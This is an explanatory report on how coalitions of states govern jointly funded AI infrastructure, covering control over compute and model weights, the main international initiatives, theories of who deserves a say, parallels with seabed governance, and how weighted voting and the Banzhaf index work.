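# How a coalition of states decides over shared AI infrastructure: whose interests count and how conflicts over control are resolved

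## What is shared AI infrastructure, and what does governing it jointly involve?

AI infrastructure consists of computing sites, chips, trained models and the services that give access to them. It is shared when several states pay for, own or run it together. Governments have pooled money before for satellites, nuclear energy and aircraft, often because few could afford such projects alone. Governing AI infrastructure jointly means agreeing on who gets time on the machines, which models to train, who may hold a copy of a finished model, and how to resolve disagreements. It also means agreeing on what money, equipment, sites or staff each contributing member state will supply.

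### Layers and rights

The infrastructure has four main layers. Chips are the processors that do the calculations. Data centres house thousands of chips and supply them with power, cooling and network connections. Training a model on those machines produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) can run the model. Access services let people send requests to a model over a network without holding its weights. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses a finer division, with 14 layers and 137 elements.

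A coalition can be strong in one layer of AI infrastructure and still depend on outside suppliers for another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Even states that build and own their data centres have to buy the chips for them from very few suppliers.

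For each layer, somebody holds the right to own it, host it, operate it, use it, and change the rules under which the others do these things. Within one country, a few closely linked parties often hold these rights, but cross-border projects divide them among parties in different countries. The 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi was announced during President Trump's visit in 2025, according to The National. Suppose an American company owns and operates the chips in one of its halls and rents them to a laboratory in France. The UAE is then the host, and the US government can change the terms for all three with a new export rule. Such renting is common, since most developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the best capability available at the time, do not own the chips they train and run them on, according to *AI Chip Owners* by the research organisation Epoch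 AI.

Liu and Turobov's counts of positions in the supply chain show how far ownership and location can diverge. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but the country itself hosts only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither ownership nor location by itself establishes government control. A state can give orders to a company based there or to a site within its borders, but whether those orders affect what matters depends on the layer of the supply chain.

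### Formal and physical control

Formal control is the right to decide under the coalition's rules, while physical control is the ability to run, stop or seize the system whatever the rules say. Suppose ten states vote nine to one to keep a training run going, and the one opposed is the host state, where the machines are located and whose law applies to them. The host state can still stop the run by cutting the power, even though the vote was valid.

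A government can exercise physical control over AI infrastructure by ordering a company to cut off access, without going to the machines itself. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made the American developer Anthropic block all foreign citizens, even those living in the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In answers to parliament, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europeans had no say in and no way to appeal. In practice, all users lost access. The Europeans were customers, so the order did not override a coalition's vote, but a coalition that ran its own model on rented American machines would be exposed to a similar order.

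A foreign provider of compute can also interfere in subtler ways than switching it off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere for a joint project, warns that such a provider could plant vulnerabilities or tamper with a model's behaviour. The paper adds that this risk may fall if better hardware security makes it harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. Model weights raise a different problem because they are so easy to copy. A coalition can expel a member that holds a copy and cancel its votes, but it cannot recall the copy.

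### Why states pool

The economic case for training a model jointly is that training costs the same however many people later use the model, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Suppose training costs *F*, serving one user costs *c*, and there are *k* states with *n* users each. If every state trains its own model, together they pay *k*(*F* + *cn*). If they train one model jointly, they pay *F* + *kcn*. This saves them (*k* − 1)*F*, all of it from training.

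Joint training makes more economic sense than joint serving, so a coalition might reasonably share training and leave serving to each member. Each member can pay to serve its own users, but no part of the shared training cost *F* belongs to one member more than another, so the members have to negotiate how to split it.

The size of *F* is still quite uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading compute cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Five equal contributors could buy that 2028 cluster for a little over $4 billion each, which a mid-sized economy could afford. But these figures look more like a minimum than an estimate of the total bill, because they extrapolate past growth rates, the training figure excludes staff, and each covers only one run or cluster, while a leading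 company may pay for several in a year. The blueprint's notes also cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that runs would reach $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's own projection for that year.

At the other extreme, the columnist Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for the European Union to build a frontier model, and suggests the idea is unrealistic. That figure covers a whole attempt to catch up, but a coalition that wanted to stay at the frontier would probably face a cost closer to it than to the cost of a single cluster. Abecassis and colleagues argue that matching American spending is neither feasible nor necessary, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Either way, any budget will soon be out of date, because the compute behind the most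 notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to Pilz and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Besides saving money, states share AI infrastructure because they fear dependence, a fear the June 2026 cut-off sharpened. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written just after the cut-off, gives the starkest version of the argument. If frontier systems bring decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States is an unreliable supplier, then a state must either own such a system or be at the mercy of those who do. He accepts the logic but doubts the premises, because models somewhat behind the frontier may be good enough, or allies may secure dependable access by making themselves useful to the American industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that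 middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

The two motives can lead members of the same coalition to disagree. A state that joined to save money will be content to rent American machines if they are cheaper, while one that joined for independence will want to pay more to avoid them.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest figures by country. Drawing on customs records, it estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries.

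The more familiar figure for the combined US and Chinese share is about 90%. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* gave this figure in September 2026, as did the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* in February. It matches the shares in the Oxford blueprint of late 2025, which were 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. The difference between 90% and 82% probably reflects the method more than any real shift. The blueprint's chart for October 2025 covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) in the United States, China and the rest of the G7, whereas Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The older shares therefore seem to describe a sample of known clusters. The Chinese share is uncertain under any method because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000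 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be around a third of the country's compute.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This figure is close to the American share by location only by coincidence, because these companies also run data centres abroad. So not all of the 18% of compute outside the United States and China is available for other states to pool. In an Oxford count cited by GZERO Media, American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

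### Three kinds of coalition

States currently cooperate on AI in three ways: they own machines together, coordinate the supply chains those machines depend on, or try to set rules for what others build. Members decide very different things in each case, although news coverage tends to call all three AI alliances.

Joint ownership is the rarest form of shared infrastructure. The main working example is EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating European states buy and run supercomputers. Its members have money and hardware at stake, so they need binding rules on votes, contributions and machine time.

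Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a coalition on supply chains, covering minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and logistics. American leadership was part of the design. In the founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories recall President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said in a talk published by the Hudson Institute that the coalition's aims included making American-led systems "the global default". Membership still grew quickly. After the second summit in June 2026, Bean counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The European Commission had signed for the EU that month (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

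Alongside the summit, 35 economies also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. Its wording is noncommittal. The signatories "express our desire", "plan to deepen cooperation" and will "explore opportunities" to export AI technology jointly. They favour light regulation and wider access to compute, but create no budget, voting rule or common property. Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Anthropic's models were cut off in the same month as the summit, and the order made no exception for citizens of member states.

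In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration. Anews lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect sensitive AI technology and the infrastructure it depends on, including energy, transport and digital platforms, and to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. This is closer to an organisation than the June text was, but it is still about protecting what each participant already has.

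Rule-setting coalitions have mostly different members. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. By the next day 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, but Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The statement is not binding, and the Hindustan Times'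 *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds.

France launched its own initiative, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. According to Al Bayan, six states signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), along with companies and civil-society groups. China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September statement and the San Francisco Declaration.

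As of early December 2026, no coalition of states is known to jointly own a frontier model. Leicht describes how middle powers failed for years to get anywhere near the frontier, and Keynes counted only one European model among the top 64 in November. Several groups have drafted plans for a joint project, and in September President Macron invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment. On 2 December the French presidency announced the launch of EFAI, a European research initiative in sovereign AI, in a headline beside the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). EFAI is a public-private venture, so both companies and governments may expect a say in what it produces.

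## Who has a claim to a say, and what is owed to those left outside?

The founders of a coalition have to argue from some principle about who gets a say, because a vote on the question would already need a list of voters. They have at least five principles to choose from. A state may claim a say because it contributes, is as sovereign as the others, has many people, is affected by the coalition's decisions, or is under the coalition's power.

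### Five grounds for a say

One argument for giving contributors a say is that members that put money, equipment, sites or staff into a project lose the most if it fails, and those who bear the losses from a decision should help make it. Another is that a state will pay less, or nothing, if it expects the others to outvote it on how to spend its money. But states differ in what they can afford. If $100 million buys every state the same number of votes, a rich state can buy influence with a small share of its budget.

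Diplomacy traditionally treats states as equals, and the UN Charter makes this a founding principle. The argument is that no state has authority over another, so a joint rule binds a state only because that state agreed to it, and states whose agreement is equally necessary should count equally. This protects small countries but treats people unequally. Dominica, with roughly 70,000 inhabitants, signed the treaty for China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Pakistan, with about 250 million, had signed two weeks earlier. If each state has one vote, a person in Dominica has about 3,500 times as much weight as a person in Pakistan.

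Counting people instead of states removes that distortion. The premises are that every person's interests matter equally and that a government represents the claims of all its people. In a worldwide body, India and China would together hold more than a third of the votes, and the states that paid for the machines would have little reason to stay. The second premise is also doubtful where citizens cannot vote their government out.

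A fourth argument is that people whose lives a decision changes should have a part in making it, whether or not they paid for anything. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came close to this view at the Shanghai conference where China announced WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports his speech, in which he said that all humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future, and concluded that "every nation needs a seat at the table." He moved from people to states without explaining how a seat for a government gives its people a say.

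The last ground is narrower, because it depends on power instead of effects. Whoever makes rules for others and can force them to comply owes them a say in those rules. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that foreigners should have a say in a state's border controls because the state enforces those controls against them too. The American order of June 2026 that cut off Anthropic's newest models affected Europeans but bound only an American company, so the Europeans' complaint is much stronger on the fourth ground than on the fifth.

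### The all-affected principle and its critics

Philosophers call the argument from effects the all-affected principle, and Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is the usual starting point for the debate. Goodin begins with the problem that a group cannot choose its own first members democratically. States normally use territory, nationality or history to decide who belongs. Goodin argues that these matter only as rough signs that people's interests are linked, and that a better rule would include everyone whose interests the decision affects.

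A rule that gives a vote to everyone a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome may depend on who votes. Suppose a coalition has enough compute for one large training run and must choose between a model that designs drugs and a model that handles customer calls. Only the second would put call-centre workers in Manila out of work, so nobody can tell whether these workers qualify for a vote until the vote is over. Whoever sets the agenda can make this worse by leaving out options that would give inconvenient people a vote.

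Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might affect. A frontier model could change wages, prices or security almost anywhere, so almost everyone alive would have a claim to vote on almost everything the coalition did. Many critics think this is reason enough to reject the principle. Goodin accepts the implication and looks for second-best arrangements where a worldwide vote is impracticable, such as legal limits on what the group can do to outsiders or a requirement to compensate those it harms.

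Robert Nozick had attacked the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it much earlier, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters enormously to all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to one person however much others care about them, and a contributor could argue the same about a data centre it has paid for. But the example works because readers already believe the woman has a right to decide alone. Whether a group of governments has such a right over a technology that changes other countries' labour markets is the point in dispute. Defenders of the principle who reply this way, however, need a separate theory of which interests count.

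Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), address the problem of including everyone by making power proportional to stakes. Including the whole world then does little harm, because people with almost nothing at stake get almost no weight. Among states, however, someone would have to measure the stakes, and every government would have reason to exaggerate its own. Another option is to give up on votes and require only that the coalition take the affected interests into account. It might have to study how a model would affect call-centre workers, publish its findings and respond to objections. This is probably the most useful form of the principle for a coalition of states. The principle is a poor guide to who should vote, but it explains why a coalition can owe something to people who have paid nothing.

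### Three hard cases

Suppose a coalition trains a frontier model, and its members include the Netherlands, a small state that makes an essential machine, and Pakistan, a populous state that would pay little. The Philippines is outside the coalition and stands to lose jobs. The three countries rank quite differently under the five grounds.

| Ground | Netherlands | Pakistan | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
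| Contribution | Modest in money, vital in equipment | Small in money, larger as a share of income | None |
| Equality of states | One vote | One vote | None while it stays outside |
| Population | About 18 million | About 250 million | About 115 million, if outsiders count |
| Being affected | Moderately | Heavily | Heavily, in a few occupations |
| Being subject to power | Yes, as a member | Yes, as a member | Only if access comes with conditions |

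The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If each member's contribution is measured by what the coalition would lose if it left, the Dutch contribution is very large. But this method fails when several members are indispensable. If new chips require Dutch machines, a Taiwanese factory and American design software, losing any one supplier stops production. Each could claim 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%, so the coalition would need another formula to scale the claims down.

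A right to a say also differs from leverage. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, so it could slow the coalition's growth even if it had no vote. The other members might give it extra votes to secure its cooperation. They would probably want those votes back if a rival to ASML began selling equally good machines, which suggests that they gave the votes because of the government's leverage and not because it had a right to them.

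Pakistan's case depends on how the coalition measures contributions. Its economy is about a third the size of the Netherlands', so if both states gave 0.1% of national income, Pakistan would pay about a third as much but make a similar sacrifice, or a greater one because many of its people are poor. That supports giving Pakistan a larger say than its payment alone would, but not a say in proportion to its population, because a government could then control a project that others had financed, and no state would want to finance it.

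The Philippine claim is harder to judge. Outsourcing employs well over a million Filipinos, and a model that handles customer calls cheaply could end many of their jobs. Still, a firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival does not normally get a vote on the rival's plans. The coalition's model also adds little to the loss if American companies already sell models that do the same work. The claim is stronger if the coalition causes losses that would not otherwise occur, for example by supplying the model at cost to its members' firms and refusing everyone else. Even then, access on equal terms or money to retrain workers would address lost wages more directly than a vote on training runs.

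### Whom governments speak for

In practice, all five grounds lead to a seat for a government. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), which covers the period to mid-2025, finds that firms and civil-society groups now take part in much AI diplomacy, but states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments. It also finds that only a few states take part steadily in the most significant forums. A call-centre worker in Manila can therefore reach a coalition only through a ministry that must also consider employers, allies and its own budget, and that may not take part in the coalition's discussions.

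Governments also speak for companies. Dutch delegates would find it hard to separate the interests of the Netherlands from those of ASML, and often they would have no reason to try, since the company's jobs and taxes are Dutch interests too. Conflicts are easier to see when citizens and firms want different things from the coalition, such as when citizens want cheap access to a model and a domestic developer wants protection. A coalition could require members to consult at home before important votes, but it has no good way to check whether governments take the responses into account.

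People not yet born have no delegate. Their interests differ from those of present voters mainly over irreversible decisions, such as publishing model weights. A coalition could appoint a guardian with the power to delay such decisions, but present governments would choose the guardian, who would have to guess what future people want. It may be simpler to make irreversible decisions harder to take than reversible ones.

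### How members get in

Whatever founders believe about these grounds, they apply it mostly through the test for entry. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the tests of 15 instruments and institutions for governing AI. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded how each body admits members, and gave it up to five points for organisation, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also rated how strongly its founding text emphasised seven families of principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of the seven go into an index:

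orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Four of the 15 require shared values: the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the international network of AI safety institutes. All four score between −1 and −1.5, on the side of rights and safety. Four others are open to any state: the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, WAICO, and the 2023 Chinese initiative that WAICO grew out of. WAICO scores +2 and the 2023 initiative +1.5. Guey and colleagues conclude from this that no established multilateral body was at once open to any state, free of a values test and centred on development, and that WAICO was designed to fill the gap.

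The gap is real but smaller than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all states, has the top score for development and scores +1 on the index, half a point below the Chinese initiative. A slightly different reading of one principle would give the two the same score. The index is also lopsided. It adds the scores for three families and subtracts those for two, so a text with top scores on all five would get +1 instead of 0. Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not check whether independent coders would agree, they picked 15 cases from more than a hundred, and they assessed WAICO from a statement of intent but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts.

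Most of these bodies produce principles, and a coalition that owns machines would have more at stake in choosing a membership test. Shared values give members some reason to trust one another with model weights, but a values test excludes many of the people the model will affect. A coalition that admits everyone can hardly let every member hold a copy of the weights. Tests of capability, like the one Guey and colleagues attribute to the OECD, favour states that already have the technology. Regional tests are easy to apply, but a neighbour with no chips does not obviously have a better claim than a distant state that makes them. A coalition could let many states use a model and only a few hold the weights, but it would then need a separate test for each.

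### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one of five points for organisation in June 2026, but that score is now out of date. On 16 July, 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, and by 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to Xinhua's report of a foreign ministry briefing. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the treaty later that month. The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force, and no third was publicly known in early December. The Russian business site Klerk gave 26 November as the starting date, but that seems to be the day Russia's own decree took effect. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*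 nevertheless describes a first WAICO summit in Beijing.

The members are much as Guey and colleagues predicted. The first 29 included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of South-East Asia, but no G7 or EU state, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The treaty sets no political condition for entry. Guey and colleagues also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which is roughly right, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both. China has been seeking more members. It invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, and UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States in November.

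Under the treaty's rules, as Magliveras (2026) describes them, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of its members attend. It seeks consensus first, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if exactly 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough, which is fewer than half the membership. (With the original 29 members, 14 votes would be enough, one more than Magliveras gives.) He worries most about the early months. With three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other state present abstained and abstentions did not count as votes, because two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two.

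None of this gives China a veto or more votes than Dominica. Its advantages come from having proposed the organisation, hosting it and keeping the treaty. Contributing more money does not bring more votes either. Members will pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into contribution classes, and the Council may consider their ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other outsiders if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes.

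WAICO gives member states equal votes but sets their contributions by something closer to ability to pay. Rich members can probably accept this because so little is at stake. The functions Magliveras lists include matching supply with demand, building skills, aligning standards and encouraging open-source development, but not running jointly owned compute. The same voting rule would be harder to accept in an organisation where 18 small contributors could redirect a training run that cost billions.

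### Four things outsiders may be owed

A coalition that refuses someone a vote may still owe them something else, such as a voice, a share of the benefits, protection from harm or a route to join. The reasons for each are different, and a coalition can grant one without the others.

A voice is a chance to be heard before the decision, and by itself it may change very little. In November 2025 the US agency that leases the American seabed invited comments on mining east of Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. More than 60,000 comments opposed the plan, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed to hold the lease sale anyway, on 16 December. Consultation has more influence when the decision-maker must give reasons that a court can examine.

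Claims to a share of the benefits are common in AI diplomacy. At the WAICO summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries. Such claims can rest on need, or on the fact that models learn from text written by people all over the world, but neither reason determines how large the share should be. Contributors will object that free access for outsiders destroys the reason to pay. This is a serious objection to sharing everything, but it is weak when only some of the benefits are shared. Access also need not be free, since an outside country could pay to serve its own users.

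Protection from harm is the hardest of the four to refuse, since a state is entitled not to be damaged by a project whether or not it joins or approves of it. This is close to Goodin's second-best solution. Under the US seabed mining law, for example, anyone with a valid legal interest that "is or may be adversely" affected by mining can sue the agency that issues permits or the permit holder, but the law gives them no vote. For AI, protection might include testing before release and liability for cyberattacks that a stolen model made possible. Losing business to a better product would not normally count as harm, so the Philippine call-centre workers would have to rely on a claim to benefits.

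A route to join matters most to states that could not afford to be founders. Any state can become a party to the UN treaty on the high seas, which covers marine life beyond national waters, by depositing its ratification, whereas WAICO's Council has to approve new applicants. Even under the open system, states that ratify late miss early decisions. Only parties can vote at the high seas treaty's first meeting in January 2027, which will settle its funding and working methods. AllAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* warned that African states that had not ratified by 12 December would miss that vote, and counted 32 outside the treaty and 22 inside. It added that small delegations cannot follow several negotiations at once, so a seat may bring little influence. The founders of an AI coalition will likewise make many of the important choices before other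 states join.

### What happened on the seabed

States have already tried to provide all four of these for the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the deep seabed outside national waters, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any of it, and mining there must benefit mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica administers the area and has 172 members, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

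The common heritage principle is hard to transfer to AI because somebody has to build and pay for a data centre, whereas the lumps of manganese, nickel and cobalt on the ocean floor formed naturally. The seabed is still a useful comparison because the Authority faced the same question of how to combine the claims of investors, poor states and states that stood to lose.

The International Seabed Authority's original rules, agreed in 1982, favoured poorer states. They would have made mining companies transfer technology, limited production, and required members to help finance the Authority's own mining enterprise. The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries did not join. A second agreement in 1994 removed those obligations and strengthened the industrial states' position in the Council, the Authority's executive body.

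The Council has 36 members. Four seats go to the largest consumers or importers of the minerals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Six go to developing states with special interests, such as those with large populations or no coast, and the other 18 balance representation among the world's regions. Each group of four forms a chamber, and the developing states among the remaining 24 members form another. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of those voting and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four largest investors can therefore block a proposal that all 33 other members support.

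Three exporters can do the same. Their mines would lose business to seabed mining, so their position resembles that of the Philippines in the example above. The Authority has given some of those who stand to lose the power to block decisions, which is far more than a right to comment, but only members can use it. The International Maritime Organization also gives states a say on several grounds. Legal 500's *IMO Council Status* (2026) lists ten seats for the main providers of shipping, ten for the main trading states and 20 for states with other maritime interests, chosen to represent the major regions.

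The 1994 agreement even reserved a place among the consumers for the state that had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect. That state, the United States, signed the agreement but has never ratified it or taken the place.

The benefits have not arrived either, because commercial mining has not begun. In July 2026 the members again failed to agree on a mining code, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental damage. The Authority sets aside areas for developing states. Nauru and Tonga sponsored exploration contracts in such areas, but the contractors are subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Poor states may still lack the capital or skills to use a share reserved for them, and a foreign partner that brings both will want much of the return.

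Those contractors have fared better as outsiders without a vote. After the Authority singled them out for possible breaches of their contracts, they complained to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested and to observe due process, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports. The Authority's Assembly also gave mining companies provisional observer status that month, over the objections of the environmental group WWF.

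Meanwhile the United States has begun to create its own process for permitting seabed mining. President Trump ordered faster permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, part of which overlaps with areas its sister companies hold from the Authority. According to WorkBoat, NOAA found in April that the application was complete enough to process, though this is not an approval. Conservation groups have sued over the exploration part of the application, saying that NOAA withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said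 it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

The Authority has few means of stopping a state that never joined. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the Authority's Assembly was due to consider asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber about the legal consequences of mining by non-members. The Assembly probably did not make the request, since WWF counted the companies' observer status as the only substantial decision apart from the budget. Individual members still have some influence over companies that depend on their ports, courts or markets, so American licences carry legal risks.

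An AI coalition would face a similar imbalance. It could reserve a seat for the United States on generous terms, as the seabed negotiators did, but the United States already has most of the world's compute and can do without the seat. The states that most need to join have the least to offer in return.

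## How are votes counted, and how much power does a vote give?

After settling who belongs, the founders of a coalition have to decide how many votes each member gets and how many a proposal needs to pass, which is called the quota. The quota is worth negotiating too, because a member's voting power, meaning how often its vote changes the result, depends on both. This power can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes.

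### Ways of counting

Under one state, one vote, the rule WAICO uses, Dominica's vote counts as much as Russia's. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what they pay or own. Population weighting is a form of weighted voting that bases the number of votes on population. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, typically one of states and one of people or money, so that neither many small members nor a few large ones can pass it alone.

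Weighted voting is fairly unusual. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, reports that after the Second World War about 45% of international organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Those with weighted votes are mostly development banks and commodity organisations, which have an obvious measure to base the weights on, such as capital paid in or tonnes exported.

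The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, mixes equality with contribution. As Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, explains, every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 units of the IMF's reserve asset that it contributes. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, nearly all of them basic, and the United States has 831,394. (The IMF calls the contributions "quotas", which has nothing to do with the quota for passing a proposal.)

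Any measure of contribution goes out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, yet it has only about 6% of the IMF's votes. Many observers think frustration with this gap helped lead China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A coalition that weighted votes by compute would have the same problem sooner, because chips lose their value within a few years. It could recalculate the weights every year, but the members likely to lose votes would have to agree to that at the start.

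### Critical members and the Banzhaf index

Measures of voting power start with the possible groups of members voting yes. A winning coalition is a group whose votes reach the quota. "Coalition" here means a group of members voting yes, not the whole alliance of states. A member is critical in a winning coalition if the others would fall short of the quota without it.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 that a member's power is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had published much the same idea in 1946. If ηᵢ is that number for member *i*, and there are *n* members, the Banzhaf index is

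βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The members' indices add up to 1. Dividing ηᵢ instead by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the probability that member *i* decides the result if each of the others votes by tossing a coin.

Suppose states A, B, C and D hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes. The table lists every group that wins when the quota is more than 50 votes, and shows which members of each group are critical under that quota and under a two-thirds quota.

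| Group voting yes | Votes | Critical, quota above 50 | Critical, quota of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 65 | A, B | Group loses |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Group loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | Group loses |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Group loses |
| A, B, C | 85 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | Nobody | A |

With a quota above 50, A is critical six times and each of the other states twice, for a total of 12. A's index is 6/12, or 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. B's 25 votes give it no more power than D's 15, because either state can bring A's 40 votes above the quota, and B, C and D can win without A only if all three vote together. Moving five votes from B to D would not change any state's index. If votes were allocated in proportion to payments, B would pay two thirds more than D for the same power.

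With a quota of two thirds, A is critical four times and the others still twice each, so the total is 10. A's index falls to 0.4 because it now needs two partners instead of one, and the others' indices rise to 0.2 each. But A also gains a veto, because B, C and D have only 60 votes between them and can no longer pass anything without it.

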